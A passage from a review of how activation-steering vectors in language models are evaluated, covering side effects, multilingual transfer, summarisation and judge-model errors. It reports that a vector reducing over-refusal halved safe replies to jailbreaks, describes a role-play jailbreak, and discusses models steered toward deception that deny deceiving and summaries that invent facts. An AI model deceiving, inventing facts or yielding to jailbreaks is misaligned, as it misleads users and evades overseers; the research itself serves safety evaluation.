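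A high autonomy score in SteerEval doesn't show that the vector covers every facet of autonomy. The judge gives one concept score per reply, so a model that always talks about making its own choices could score well without ever disagreeing with the user. SteerEval's three levels describe the same trait in increasing detail, so they test precision more than breadth.

### Checking what else changed

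In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, or freedom from side effects. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behaviours stay the same, and robust specificity means they stay the same under unusual conditions, such as an attack. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, only two checked related behaviours, and none checked them under unusual conditions.

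They tested all three on vectors that stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect the model's safety, they included refusals of harmful requests among the positive examples. With a difference-in-means vector on Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.84 | 0.92 |
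| Safe replies to harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.27 |

A jailbreak is a text designed to get round a model's safeguards, for instance by asking it to play an all-powerful character. The steered model gave half as many safe replies to jailbreaks as the unsteered one, even though the first two rows look like a success and scores for general knowledge and mathematics did not change significantly. The activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encouraged answers to the jailbreaks. The other three models' scores for safe replies to jailbreaks fell by 0.15 or 0.16.

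Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly. They steered three models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. To summarise the unintended changes, they take the square root of the average squared change:

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²)

where y and y′ are the scores on an untargeted dataset before and after steering, and n is the number of such datasets. Suppose there are four. If one score drops by 0.30 and the others don't change, the result is √(0.09/4) = 0.15. If all four drop by 0.15, the result is the same. The measure therefore has the same weakness as an average over facets, and because it squares the changes, it also counts improvements as side effects.

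The separate results are more useful. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and pretending to have human traits, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These are the worst cases among many combinations of method, model and target, but a developer who tested only hallucination would have missed them.

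The largest of these evaluations is SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues. It compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 15 measures that include language quality, mathematics, bias and jailbreaks. It averages 11 of the losses equally into a side-effect score and plots that score against how strongly the replies show the concept. On both models, any activation-steering method that showed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects. The best methods did show it more strongly, so a developer who needs a very strong effect might accept the side effects. Equal weights might also not suit every application, since someone building a mathematics tutor would care more about mathematics than about bias in ambiguous questions.

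SteerScope also tests whether vectors built from English examples work on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes relative to the unsteered 2B model, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept: English → other languages | Loss of relevance: English → other languages | Loss of fluency: English → other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
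| Trained vector with a gate at every layer | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

In other languages, the difference-in-means vector had the same effect on the concept as in English but did more than twice the damage. A transfer test that scored only the concept would have shown perfect transfer.

### Summaries that invent good news

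Some side effects of steering are easier to see in summaries, because a reader can compare a summary with its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families at steering strengths from −5 to 5.

Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability, but it produced toxic text only at strengths of about 2 or more, where the writing usually became repeated insults. For the other properties, as strength rose, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that was not in the article, and then repeated words associated with the target. A judge that sees only the summary would probably count the invented good news as successful positive steering.

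On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a neutral prompt gave news summaries an average sentiment of −0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong, and prompting had almost no effect on quality. Combining them worked best. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to get there. A prompt combined with a weak vector is therefore a useful extra condition in the protocol, since a vector may add to a prompt's effect even if it is less effective than the prompt on its own.

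The summarisation study also checked each vector's effect on the other properties. Steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not make them toxic. This makes sense, since insults are negative but bad news isn't insulting. The table of untargeted effects therefore needs two entries for each pair of properties, one for each vector's effect on the other property.

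### Which evaluations test behaviour with several parts

None of these evaluations measures how many facets of a behaviour a vector covers, or whether those facets appear together in one reply. The summarisation study, AxBench and SteerScope each steered one property or concept at a time.

Goyal and Daumé come closest to testing a whole behaviour, because the one they want makes conflicting demands on the model. It should answer harmless requests, refuse harmful ones and keep refusing when someone disguises them. They score these parts separately, and would have missed the failure they found if they had averaged the scores. *SteeringSafety* could also be used to test the parts of a behaviour separately. One of its hallucination targets covers three different failures: ignoring a text that contradicts what the model believes, overlooking a contradiction within a text, and answering when the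 text doesn't contain the answer. Reporting how many of the three a single vector improves would need no new data. Among the earlier experiments, Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closest by sorting evil replies into four kinds, though they did this to describe their vectors and did not set a standard for coverage.

### Errors in the judge

Nearly all of these scores come from another language model. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that matched or nearly matched the target subject but got a concept score of 0. They also had Danish undergraduates rate some replies. The students were generally more generous than the judge model on some of the scores, but their ratings showed no clear sign that the judge model was biased towards one steering method over another. The trial was small, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

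If a judge is equally strict about every facet, comparisons between vectors remain valid, although a fixed threshold will exclude some facets that a human would accept. Errors that differ between facets do more harm. Suppose a vector produces mockery and manipulation equally often, each in 40% of replies to the relevant questions. The judge recognises 90% of the mockery but only 50% of the manipulation, which is subtler, and it wrongly reports each in 5% of the replies that don't contain it. It will report mockery in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39% of replies and manipulation in 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. With a threshold of 30%, the vector would seem to miss manipulation.

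Human labels for a sample of replies make it possible to correct this. If d is the share of real cases the judge recognises and f the share of other replies it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

For manipulation, this gives (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.40, as it should. The sample has to include steered replies, because a judge may make different mistakes on strange or broken text, and each facet needs its own sample. A similar problem arose in the summarisation study, where automatic measures of readability disagreed with one another once strong steering had damaged the text.

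A single trait score also can't distinguish a subtle portrayal from a caricature, as Bas and Novak warned. One remedy is to ask the judge narrower questions with checkable answers, such as whether the reply contains a false statement, which sentence contains it and whom it would harm. A human can verify these answers much faster than a malice score of 73.

### When the steered model fills in a questionnaire

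Questionnaires don't need a judge, because the answer is a letter or a number. They also take little compute, and researchers can test every vector on the same questions. But even a badly disturbed model has to choose one of the fixed answers. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that success on a questionnaire may not carry over to open questions. Tan and colleagues found that part of the effect can come from a preference for the letter A.

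A further problem with asking the model about itself is that its self-description can change separately from its conduct, as happened in the risk-taking experiments. If a vector makes a model more deceptive, the model may become more likely to deny that it deceives people, so its score on a deception questionnaire may fall because the steering worked. To test such a vector, the tester needs to know a fact that the model has a reason to hide, like the leaked access key in the honesty experiments of Herbster and colleagues. The tester can then compare the model's account with what happened.
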